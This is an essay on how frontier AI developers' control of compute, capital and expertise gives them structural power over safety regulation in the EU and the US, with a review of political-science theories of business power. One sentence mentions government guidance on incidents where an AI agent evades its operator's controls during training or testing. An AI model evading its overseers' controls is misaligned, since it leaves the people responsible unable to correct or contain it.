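# How AI developers' control of technology and capital gives them leverage over safety regulation

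## AI developers, regulators and the rules between them

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules to prevent those models from causing serious harm. The same governments also want investment, computing power, the models themselves and knowledge of how the models behave, all of which the companies control. Political scientists have long argued that such dependence can give a business influence over policy even when it doesn't lobby or make threats. Testing that claim on AI requires knowing something about the companies, the rules they now face and what regulators lack.

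### Who builds the models, and on what

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clear examples of frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten such firms and that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

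Much of that money goes on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that a developer uses to train a model and run it for customers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues list compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, with skilled people needed to combine them. Compute is the only physical input of the three. An inspector can count chips, a seller can refuse to supply them, and a few firms dominate the key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and much harder to control.

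Developers rarely own everything they need. Chip makers such as Nvidia design the processors, cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity at scale, run many of the data centres, and investors fund the work. These roles overlap a good deal. Google trains frontier models and also rents out compute. Amazon and Microsoft are cloud providers that also build their own models, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. A rule aimed at model developers can therefore apply to a company that also hosts a ministry's data.

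A statute needs a more precise boundary than "at or near the frontier", and lawmakers have mostly used training compute. A 2026 Utah bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor trigger. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. They would prefer the law to cover companies, for instance based on annual spending on AI research. Either test relies heavily on the developer's own records, and outsiders do not know whether even the full-size o1 exceeded the compute threshold.

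### Evaluations, frameworks and open weights

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A safety evaluation might check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to evaluate. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking can be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, so the tester has to read the whole record of its steps.

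A company safety framework is a document, written by the developer, that links test results to precautions. OpenAI's framework bars the release of any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards are sufficient, and for "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including ones from Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for their own revision, so a company can change its framework if it finds it inconvenient.

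The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot take the model back. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and sells access through servers it controls, so it can monitor how people use the model and cut them off. A regulator who wants to examine a closed model's internals therefore needs the company's agreement or the legal power to compel access.

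### What counts as a safety rule

A safety rule is a binding or agreed requirement meant to limit serious harm from AI models, such as a duty to test, disclose, secure the weights or delay release. The definition includes agreed requirements because much of what governs frontier developers in December 2026 is not law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical incidents to the state. Developers still choose much of what goes into their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, and has public bodies check the results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that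 mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the American rules. Several bills in Congress would impose duties nationwide, but none had become law when Tam wrote.

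The European Union also has a statute, the AI Act, and an accompanying code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out concrete ways to meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories benefit from a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. To enforce the Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand evaluations, restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, as The Next Web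 reported. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information.

At a lower level, technical standards specify how to carry out a test, keep a log or secure a system. A standard usually isn't binding until a law or contract refers to it, but a missing standard can delay a law. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EU lawmakers postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the matching standards were late. The nearest American equivalent for frontier models is guidance, not strictly a standard. In autumn 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent evades its operator's controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's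 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body or an outside evaluator examine a model on terms that both accept. The US federal version, which the White House completed in August 2026, is a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that participation is voluntary. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had not released the framework. The administration later declined to give key papers to a non-profit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has broken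 the terms, which makes it hard to call them rules.

The last kind of rule is the voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR could find twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and no court can make the other companies publish theirs. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, although its signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

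### What regulators need from industry

Writing any rule, and checking that companies obey it, requires facts about what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong. Most of these facts originate inside the company. Regulators are trying to find other ways to get them. The AI Office now runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

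Documents alone are not enough, so regulators also need access to the models and to the people who built them. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who let outsiders see non-public material typically do so through individual contracts, and can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The access can be extensive. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside evaluators who may see partly trained versions of models, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers responsible. OpenAI was under some pressure to grant this access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that California had just sued the company over safety incidents, and that OpenAI linked the arrangement to its promises under the Accord. The Associated Press points out that where no law compels access, a developer can still limit what evaluators see or stop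 using them.

The EU unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. At CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and there was still no permanent head by November.

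AI developers also want to hire the people who can do this work. Dean Ball, who wrote with Ramakrishnan about the government's lack of technical expertise, later joined a White House science office and is now at OpenAI. One person who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* has moved to Anthropic, and another went into government, at California's Office of Emergency Services.

A regulator's computing capacity affects what its tests can find. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that many recent models perform better when given more computing time. A regulator with little compute may therefore see weaker performance from a model than a well-funded attacker would. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and a small fraction of the cost of a single frontier system. A public body with so little money will probably have to borrow some computing capacity from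 the industry it is testing, or test less.

Political permission is different because elected officials, not companies, grant it. It can disappear quickly. The Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House told that chamber's leader in a February 2026 letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. No federal statute overrides state AI laws, but an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force whose only job is to challenge them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Permission can also expand. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two weeks after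 the election, California published proposals for further safety legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

AI companies lobby over safety rules, and researchers can look for evidence of this in meetings, letters and payments. But a company may also shape a rule without asking for anything. An official who hopes for a new data centre, or who needs a developer's cooperation to test its next model, might soften a draft before any company has read it.

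## Structural power, and how it differs from lobbying and capture

A firm has what political scientists call structural power when officials depend on something it controls, expect to lose some of it if they displease the firm, and act differently as a result, whether or not the firm lobbies. For example, an official might soften a draft rule because she hopes for a data centre, and a lobbying register would not record that influence.

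A company's structural power depends on the loss an official expects from regulating it, so a government's dependence on the company is not enough. A ministry may run its payroll on a cloud provider's servers and still regulate that provider without hesitation, because the minister is sure the company won't give up the contract. The expected loss also doesn't have to come from resentment, since a company might cancel a project simply because a rule has made the project unprofitable.

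### Lindblom, Block and Strange

The best-known version of the idea comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He had been a leading pluralist, someone who thinks that many groups compete for influence over government and none dominates. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a "privileged position" that other groups lack. In a market economy, a government usually can't order a company to build a factory, so it has to make building one attractive. Companies' decisions affect jobs and wages as much as many laws do, which gives politicians who want to win elections good reason to keep managers willing to invest. Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, take from Lindblom the point that firms' influence goes beyond the money they spend supporting politicians and ideas.

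Lindblom sharpened the argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982). If a reform cuts profits, firms invest less and hire fewer people, and voters blame the government. This punishment results from ordinary business decisions, many of them made by managers who aren't thinking about politics, so nobody has to organise it.

Lindblom did not claim that business always wins. *The Structural Power of Business* (Marsh, Akram and Birkett, 2016) reports that he once called himself a ".4 pluralist", because governments control policy and have a legitimacy that companies lack. He also thought business had a separate source of power, the ability to manipulate what citizens want.

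The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from Marxist premises. In a 1977 essay, republished by Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, he asked why governments tend to protect business even when no businesspeople are directing them. He argued that officials of any ideology need a reasonable level of economic activity, because they depend on tax revenue and borrowing and lose public support when unemployment rises. Private investors largely determine that level, based on their general judgement of whether a country is stable, whether taxes will go up and whether agencies will interfere with them. Block called the sum of these judgements business confidence.

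He illustrated the mechanism with a left-of-centre government that wins an election and attempts major reforms:

1. Currency traders expect inflation and start to sell the country's currency.
2. The government can drop its reforms at this point. If it continues, inflation rises and money leaves the country.
3. To stop the outflow, the government imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange.
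4. The controls threaten individual firms, which cut their investment at home.
5. Unemployment and shortages follow, and the government loses the support it needs to carry on.

Each investor may only be trying to avoid a loss, but an official who has seen how investors react elsewhere knows which policies to avoid without hearing from a company. Block knew that companies also lobby, finance campaigns and sometimes conspire, but he considered these efforts secondary.

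In Block's account, business confidence can also fall in response to a reform that would have helped business in the long run, because investors look at near-term profit. An official who anticipates their reaction might therefore drop a rule that the industry would eventually have valued.

Block also specified when officials should be free to ignore this pressure from investors. In a major war, the state controls capital flows and military production keeps the economy going. In a deep depression, there is little private investment left to lose. He argued that governments had extended state power most in such periods and during post-war reconstruction.

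Lindblom and Block were mainly writing about investors in general. Neither says much about what a single company gains from controlling chips, software or expertise. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, offered a wider view in *States and Markets* (1988). For her, structural power was the ability to shape the framework within which states, companies and people deal with each other. She located it in four structures:

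- security: who protects whom, and on what terms
- production: who makes what, and by what methods
- finance: who can create credit and decide who gets it
- knowledge: who discovers things, who stores what they find, and who can keep it from others

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies Strange's approach to AI. He locates power in control over finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms, as well as models and data. He describes his propositions as conceptual and doesn't test them.

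Strange's list helps identify where dependence might exist, but her definition is too broad to show that a company changed a particular rule. A firm whose software every regulator uses has shaped the framework in which they work, even if none of them has weakened a rule because of it.

### What officials have to expect

Hacker and Pierson (2002) give a narrower account in *Business Power and Social Policy*. They write that investment decisions in thousands of separate firms create pressure on policymakers "automatically and apolitically". This pressure works as a signal, and firms don't need to organise to create it. But Hacker and Pierson also describe limits to this power. A firm that can't easily move its assets has less of it, because officials won't believe that the firm would leave. A policy that nobody expects to reduce profits creates no signal. And since many policies hurt some firms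 while helping others, the signal is often mixed.

Even when the signal is clear, fear of losing investment may lead a government to rule out an option but doesn't determine the details of whatever replaces it. Hacker and Pierson expect lobbying to matter more for those details. If they are right, AI developers' structural power should mainly keep proposals from reaching a draft bill, while their lobbying should mainly affect the wording of thresholds and exemptions.

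Their historical evidence comes from the United States before the New Deal, when individual states made most social policy. State politicians feared that employers would move to a neighboring state. By 1929 only six states had passed old-age pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide were receiving assistance under them. Most employers wanted laws to compensate workers for accidents at work, and these spread rapidly from 1910. In the 1930s the Depression shifted policymaking to Washington. Employers could not escape a federal law by moving to another state, and Congress passed the Social Security Act against the wishes of many of them.

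Business influence fell when mobility became less useful, which fits the theory. But it isn't a clean test, because the Depression also made voters angrier and business less popular. Hacker and Pierson quote a historian who blamed the failure of state pensions on opposition inspired by business organisations, which sounds like ordinary lobbying. They also have direct evidence of fear of economic harm, which state commissions repeatedly gave as their reason for putting off reform.

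*Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America*, a 2015 book on tax politics by the political scientist Tasha Fairfield, describes structural power as "investment power". It operates when policymakers expect a reform to cause capital flight or lower investment and may rule the reform out for that reason. Fairfield stresses that a sector's size and mobility aren't enough to show whether it has this power, because so much depends on the particular policy and on what officials believe will happen. She says more bluntly in *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016) that structural power is weak or irrelevant if policymakers don't believe a reform will hurt investment.

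So a company's influence depends on whether officials believe there is a risk, not on whether the risk is real. But Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, argues that market pressure is sometimes so strong that policymakers' ideas barely matter. If a finance minister wrongly believes that investors will accept a new tax, they can still move their money abroad within a week.

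It does explain why she introduced the tax, though. If she then repeals it, that is because she now expects further losses, so Fairfield's condition still describes both decisions. Kalaitzake is right that a government can't hold on to a mistaken belief for long when the penalty is quick and obvious. The penalty for an AI safety rule might be a research laboratory that a company doesn't build four years from now. Nobody can observe that directly, so officials have much more room to be wrong, in either direction.

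### Lobbying is a route, capture is a result

Instrumental power is influence that a company gains through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donating to campaigns or hiring former officials. Fairfield divides its sources into relationships with decision makers and other resources that help business press its case, including cohesion. Structural power is, roughly, the influence that companies would still have if they stopped lobbying, because officials would still fear a loss.

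In practice, companies use structural power and lobbying together. Lobbying and media campaigns can make officials worry about investment when they hadn't before. Businesses routinely say that a reform will drive investment away, and officials often don't believe them. Fairfield observes that these warnings are more likely to convince officials when the company has technical expertise, media access or close relationships with them. In a related article, Fairfield argues that either kind of power can shape a policy if it is strong enough, and that business influence is greater and more consistent when both are strong.

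Hacker and Pierson point out that a firm with enough structural power has little need to lobby, and that lobbying becomes more important where structural power fails. Spending on lobbying is therefore hard to interpret. A company that spends nothing might have no power, or enough structural power that it doesn't need to lobby. Heavy spending by AI developers would suggest they doubt that governments' dependence on them will protect them, though it wouldn't show that the dependence has no effect.

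Regulatory capture, by contrast, is an outcome. Regulation is captured when it serves the regulated industry at the public's expense, however that came about. The usual starting point is *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He disputed the view that governments regulate to correct market failures, claiming that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

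Stigler thought industries obtained favourable rules by lobbying, financing campaigns and giving politicians jobs after they left office (ProMarket, 2021). These are all forms of instrumental power, and they take collective action. A few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little and may not know it, so the producers tend to win. Another ProMarket essay, largely an appreciation of Stigler's article, lists five weaknesses in it, the first being that his famous line is overstated.

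An industry can capture its regulator without having any structural power. Stigler's examples of capture include marine insurance underwriters, and few ministers worry that underwriters will leave. Structural power can also operate without capture. Suppose an official removes a badly designed reporting duty because she fears that a developer will cancel a project. The company has influenced her, but the public has lost nothing if the duty would have produced only paperwork. Researchers trying to show capture must therefore compare the rule with what would have served the public better, while those trying to show structural power must find out why the official chose it.

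### Five cases

If a minister drops a clause because she expects, say, that a developer would otherwise put its next research centre in another country, this is structural power, even if no firm has contacted her. Political scientists call her decision an anticipated reaction. It isn't structural power if she ran out of parliamentary time or decided that the clause was badly written. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and the company's silence isn't evidence either way. A researcher would need internal memos, interviews or earlier drafts. Comparisons may also help. If the minister repeatedly dropped clauses that affected companies that could move abroad, but kept equally costly ones for companies that couldn't, that would suggest structural power.

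An exit threat is a stated or implied intention to move investment or withdraw a product if a rule passes, as when a chief executive says the company would leave. The threat is a deliberate political act, as lobbying is, but it also relies on structural power, because it only works if officials need what the company would take away. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of policymaking under President Obama, describes a range of such behaviour. At one end, companies withhold investment and demand policy changes in return for resuming it, which the article calls a capital strike. At the other, a hint that business confidence may fall is enough to influence policy.

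How much the threat added depends on what officials expected before it. If they already assumed the company would leave, the chief executive told them nothing new. If the threat was a bluff but they believed it, the company still gained influence. If it was sincere but they ignored it, the country may lose the investment, but the company has failed to change the rule.

**Company engineers draft a standard because nobody else can.** This alone is not structural power. Officials depend on the company, and Strange would probably have put the case under her knowledge structure, but the officials may not fear losing anything. Suppose the engineers write a weak test for dangerous capabilities. If officials see that it is weak but accept it because the engineers might otherwise stop helping, that is structural power. If they accept it because they can't tell that it is weak, the company has informational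 power, which comes from holding facts that a regulator needs and can't easily check. Engineers who deliberately write the standard to favour their employer are also using instrumental power. If they write a good standard, the company has done the government's work for it, and there may be no undue influence to explain.

When an official drops a rule because of true evidence that it would do harm, whether structural power is involved depends on where the harm comes from. For example, a rule might require developers to publish the full details of how they test their models for biological weapons risks, and a company might show that those details would help someone build a weapon. An official who drops the rule for that reason has responded to a good argument and not to structural power, because the danger would exist whatever the company felt about the rule.

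If the company instead shows, just as truthfully, that the rule would lead it to close a laboratory, the harm depends on the company's own decision, and an official who gives way is responding to structural power. During a dispute over business taxes in Chile, entrepreneurs warned of a slowdown. A student leader told Fairfield that any slowdown would happen "because they themselves stop investing".

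The company still has power over the official when its evidence is true, and the official may still be right to listen. If a rule would bring a tiny safety benefit and cause a town to lose its main employer, a sensible official might drop it. Calling the company's influence structural describes how it worked, without judging whether the decision was good.

**The official and the company simply agree.** This doesn't count as influence. Hacker and Pierson warn that business getting what it wants doesn't prove that it influenced the outcome. The match may be a coincidence, or companies may have come to accept a law after it passed, as many American employers who had opposed Social Security did.

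Agreement is even less informative when the options have been narrowed before the vote. The possible versions of a safety rule might range from very strict to very lax. If parliament debates only two lax versions and chooses the stricter one, the companies have lost the vote, but the important question is why the strict versions were never considered. Judging the companies' power by who won the final vote would give the wrong answer.

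An official might also agree with a company because years of dependence have shaped what she considers reasonable. Marsh and colleagues discuss research in which ideas discipline people without their knowledge, and admit that it is unclear how to show this, since nobody can observe it directly. It may well happen, but a researcher shouldn't assume it did without some evidence that the official would otherwise have thought differently.

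### Is a power that nobody exercises really power?

A company can have power over a bill even when its managers have asked for nothing and may not know that the bill exists. People often influence each other in this way. A tenant may put up with a broken boiler because she is afraid that the landlord won't renew her lease, even though the landlord has said nothing. If she complains anyway, the landlord had the capacity to influence her but didn't influence her. Similarly, dependence gives a company the capacity to influence officials, but this becomes influence only when an official acts differently because of it.

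A harder version of the objection is that ministers also plan around droughts, and nobody says that a drought has power over them. But managers, unlike droughts, could choose to act differently. Once they realise that a ministry is worried about losing them, they can start to mention in meetings that they might leave.

The objection is partly right about responsibility. A company that has never asked for a weaker rule is not to blame in the way that a company that threatened to leave might be. The remedy would also differ, because stricter lobbying laws would not reduce a fear that officials developed on their own, but a second supplier might.

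### Does the concept explain every outcome?

Suppose a company gets the rule it wants, and a theorist credits structural power. The next year the company loses, and the theorist says the state has some autonomy from business. A theory that fits both results doesn't explain why the company won one year and lost the next. Hacker and Pierson report that critics made this sort of complaint about Lindblom's prison metaphor. If the market is a prison, they said, the exercise yard is large enough for governments to follow very different policies.

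Researchers can test a claim about structural power by saying in advance what would count against it. The claim that structural power weakened an AI safety rule is false if officials expected no loss, changed the rule for some other reason, or expected a loss and adopted the rule unchanged. The theory also makes general predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Companies that can move easily should get more concessions than companies that can't, and state governments should give way more readily than national ones. Fairfield would add that popular mobilisation can cancel out business power, so concessions should shrink when many people campaign for a rule.

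In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, a review of the field, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2015) conceded that older scholarship had struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on business with how often business loses. He proposed treating structural power as a set of mutual dependencies. Governments need investment, but companies need access to markets that governments regulate. The balance varies, so some companies have leverage over a government while others don't, and some governments can play companies off against each other.

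Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, also denies that structural power has to work "automatically and apolitically", as Hacker and Pierson had defined it. Executives can recognise that a government depends on them and use that fact in a negotiation. This blurs the line between structural and instrumental power, but the two can still be distinguished. A chief executive who threatens to leave is acting politically, but with leverage that exists only because the government depends on the company.

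If structural power varies, researchers should be able to measure it. Kalaitzake describes a measure for banks, developed by Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, that uses the share of profit a bank earns abroad. A bank that makes most of its money in other countries has less to fear from regulators at home. Researchers can calculate this share before a negotiation starts, so knowing who won can't influence the measurement.

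Another of Culpepper's indicators is less convincing. He notes that countries with larger financial sectors spent more on bank bailouts, relative to the size of their economies. That fits the theory, but larger banking sectors also have larger losses to cover, so a government that did not fear its banks might have spent a similar amount.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the bank measure would be the share of its revenue that comes from the jurisdiction writing the rule. That would show only how much the developer depends on the jurisdiction. A full measure would also cover what the government gets from the developer, how quickly it could replace the developer, and what its officials believe about both.

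Kalaitzake accepts that this newer approach is good at explaining why one bank or country did better than another, but he objects that comparing outcomes can't reveal a limit that applies everywhere. If every government that hosts an AI developer were too nervous to consider a particular safety rule, there would be no variation to study. He prefers to explain what the outcomes have in common, and he allows that finance can lose occasionally while policy still favours it overall. That brings back some of the old difficulty, since a defeat for finance no longer counts for much against the theory. But he is right that comparing outcomes can miss options that no government considers. To find them, a researcher would have to look for people who proposed a stricter rule inside government and ask why it went no further.

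## The argument from investment, premise by premise

An AI developer that is choosing where to build a laboratory or data centre controls something most governments want. The claim that this gives the company influence over safety rules depends on several steps, and some are weaker than others:

1. Officials need economic growth, jobs and tax revenue.
2. Private owners decide whether and where to invest.
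3. A safety rule lowers the return that owners expect.
4. Owners respond by investing less, or by investing somewhere else.
5. Officials foresee this response.
6. Officials therefore weaken the rule, or never propose it.

*Class struggle and distribution in the United States* (Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the argument from a strong one, as applied to wages and profits. In the weak version, private control of investment sets some limit on what governments can do. Hardly anyone disputes this, because firms won't keep investing for long at zero profit. In the strong version, owners respond to any attempt to push profits below the market level by withholding investment. A downturn follows, and the government soon reverses its policy.

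For safety rules, the weak version implies only that some conceivable rule would be too expensive for any company to bear. It implies nothing about a rule that costs a developer 1% of a project's profits. Showing that developers have leverage over ordinary testing or disclosure duties requires something closer to the strong version.

### Officials need growth, and owners control investment

Not every official needs growth. A finance minister does, but the head of a safety agency with a fixed term and a legal mandate may not care much whether a data centre goes ahead. Still, the agency gets its budget and legal powers from politicians who do need growth, and they can weaken the law before the agency applies it. Voters also punish governments for disasters, so politicians have reasons to want strict rules as well as reasons to fear them. But the premise only requires growth to matter enough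 to change some decisions.

The claim that private owners decide on investment is mostly true, but governments can also build things themselves or pay others to. A state that wants computing capacity could fund a public data centre. It would usually hire private companies to equip and run the centre, and they could refuse its terms, so public money reduces the state's dependence on private companies but doesn't end it.

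Owners also compete with each other, so if one company gives up a profitable site, a rival may take it. This protects the government when the company left because its managers were annoyed, since the site is still profitable. But if the rule made the site unprofitable, it probably did so for the rival too, and the site stays empty. Officials should therefore worry less about an exit threat based on resentment than one based on costs, provided that a capable rival exists.

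### Does a safety rule lower returns?

Some safety rules might raise investors' returns. Customers may buy more from companies whose products have passed a serious test, and a moderate rule now may prevent a much harsher one after an accident. *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (2026) applies a version of the second idea to tax. It models investors who fear that someone in power will later seize their returns. Taxing those returns leaves less to seize. So as long as taxes on labour are below a certain threshold, shifting taxation from labour to capital makes seizure less likely, even though investors are formally entitled to a smaller share of their returns.

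The analogy with safety rules is loose, but a developer might reasonably prefer a predictable testing duty to the risk of an emergency ban. Investors, however, have to believe that the government will stop at the moderate rule. The tax paper assumes its division of powers and does not explain how such an arrangement would last. If investors expect many more duties to follow, a testing duty will lower their expected returns by more than it costs.

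This premise is true of only some rules, so one has to check it for each rule. A company's opposition to a rule isn't enough to establish it, since managers may dislike a rule that would leave their profits unchanged.

### Would owners really invest less?

A lower return doesn't always mean less investment. Suppose a company requires a return of at least 12% and expects 20% from a new data centre. A rule that cuts this to 19% reduces its profit but gives it no reason to cancel. The rule would change the decision if the project was only just worthwhile without it, or if a site in another country offered 19.5%. The ability to build elsewhere is so important to the argument because it means a country can lose the whole project over a one-point drop in return.

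In the best-known formal treatment of this step, *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), the political scientists Przeworski and Wallerstein asked whether a government could shift income from owners of capital to wage earners without reducing investment. In their model, the government chooses taxes and transfers. Owners receive the profits and divide them between investment and consumption. Wage earners live on wages and government transfers, and their future income depends on how much the owners invest today.

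An earlier model by the same two scholars shows why one might expect the government to fail. In it, a single union covering all workers chose labour's share of output, and identical competing firms then chose how much to invest. Przeworski recalls in his *Introduction* to the first part of Wallerstein's selected works that a union that anticipated the firms' response held back its demands considerably, because higher wages now meant less investment and lower incomes later. The union made this calculation without any threat from the firms, as an official might when considering a draft safety rule.

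Unlike the union, a government can tax the profits that owners consume and exempt the profits that they invest. A hypothetical much simpler than the published model shows why the exemption matters. In it, an owner has $100 of profit, can invest it for a year at 10%, and will then spend everything.

| Tax policy | Owner can spend now | Owner can spend next year by investing | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
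| No tax | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 40% on all profits | $60 | $63.60 | 6% |
| 40% on uninvested profits, in both years | $60 | $66 | 10% |
| 40% on uninvested profits, starting next year | $100 | $66 | −34% |

An ordinary profits tax reduces the reward for investing from 10% to 6%. A stable tax on uninvested profits leaves it at 10%, because the tax takes the same fraction whether the owner spends now or later. Even at a 90% rate, the reward would still be 10%, since the owner would be choosing between spending $10 now and $11 next year. As long as becoming poorer doesn't make owners less patient, they have no reason to invest a smaller share of their profits, and the government can transfer the revenue to wage earners.

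Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the claim of dependence is false in a static sense, meaning once the policy is in place. With the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners.

The last row of the table shows what changes when owners expect the tax. They can spend $100 now, untaxed, or invest it and have only $66 to spend next year, so they will spend it now. Investment recovers after the tax takes effect and the reward returns to 10%, but until then the government faces a slump caused by a policy that hasn't yet given wage earners anything. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that the state may be dependent on capital in this dynamic sense, because policies that don't reduce investment once in place do reduce it while owners are expecting them.

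People often cite the article for the opposite of its main conclusion. Fiorio and colleagues, for example, attribute to its authors the claim that no government "can reduce the share of income that owners of capital consume". The article states this claim as part of the theory it tests, and it rejects that theory for policies already in force.

The result can still hold when owners can move their money abroad. Coram (1994), in *Structural Dependence*, notes that scholars frequently argue that capital mobility tightens the limits on redistribution. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that it does so only when investors expect taxes to rise. If taxes are stable and fall on uninvested profits, a government can collect a lot of revenue without affecting private investment, whether or not capital is mobile.

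The static result applies only in part to AI safety rules. A testing duty adds to the cost of building or selling a model, so it is more like the ordinary profits tax than the tax on uninvested profits. A government could offset the cost, for example with a tax credit for safety testing, but it would have to pay for the credit and work out how large it should be.

The result about anticipation seems to carry over better. A company deciding whether to build a data centre that will run for fifteen years considers the rules it expects, including ones that parliament hasn't passed. A long period of drafting could therefore discourage more investment than the finished rule does. But it could also speed up investment if the rule is expected to exempt facilities built before a certain date.

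There is less evidence for economy-wide investment strikes than the argument's popularity suggests. Fiorio and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Daniele Girardi on France, where a left-wing coalition won power in 1981 and carried out an ambitious pro-labour programme. From 1981 to 1983, business investment there continued to move in line with investment in other industrial countries.

Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2020), in *Class, Power, and the Structural Dependence Thesis*, used British data from a much longer period, 1892 to 2018. If the strong version is right, a rise in wages' share of national income should reduce profits, investment and employment until wages fall back, so the share should stay within a narrow range in the long run. They found some evidence of this effect in the short run. But in the long run the share varied far more than the strong version allows, and the relative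 power of workers and employers helped to explain the variation.

This is less reassuring for a government than it sounds, because a minister facing an election in two years has to worry about the short-run squeeze even if the economy would adjust within ten years. The study also covers wages and profits for a whole country, so it can't show whether a particular AI developer would cancel a particular project.

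### Officials foresee the loss and weaken the rule

Officials are not good at predicting investment, because they rarely see a company's internal projections and the company has a reason to exaggerate. But expecting a loss of investment is enough to influence policy, as Fairfield stresses, and some officials have clearly acted on that expectation. The German chancellor Helmut Schmidt said that today's profits are tomorrow's investments and the next day's jobs. Fiorio and colleagues also cite research by Mark Wickham-Jones showing that Britain's Labour Party explicitly based its programmes in the 1990s and 2000s on the belief that private investment tightly limits redistribution. If Fiorio and colleagues' own findings for Britain are right, Labour gave up options it could have kept.

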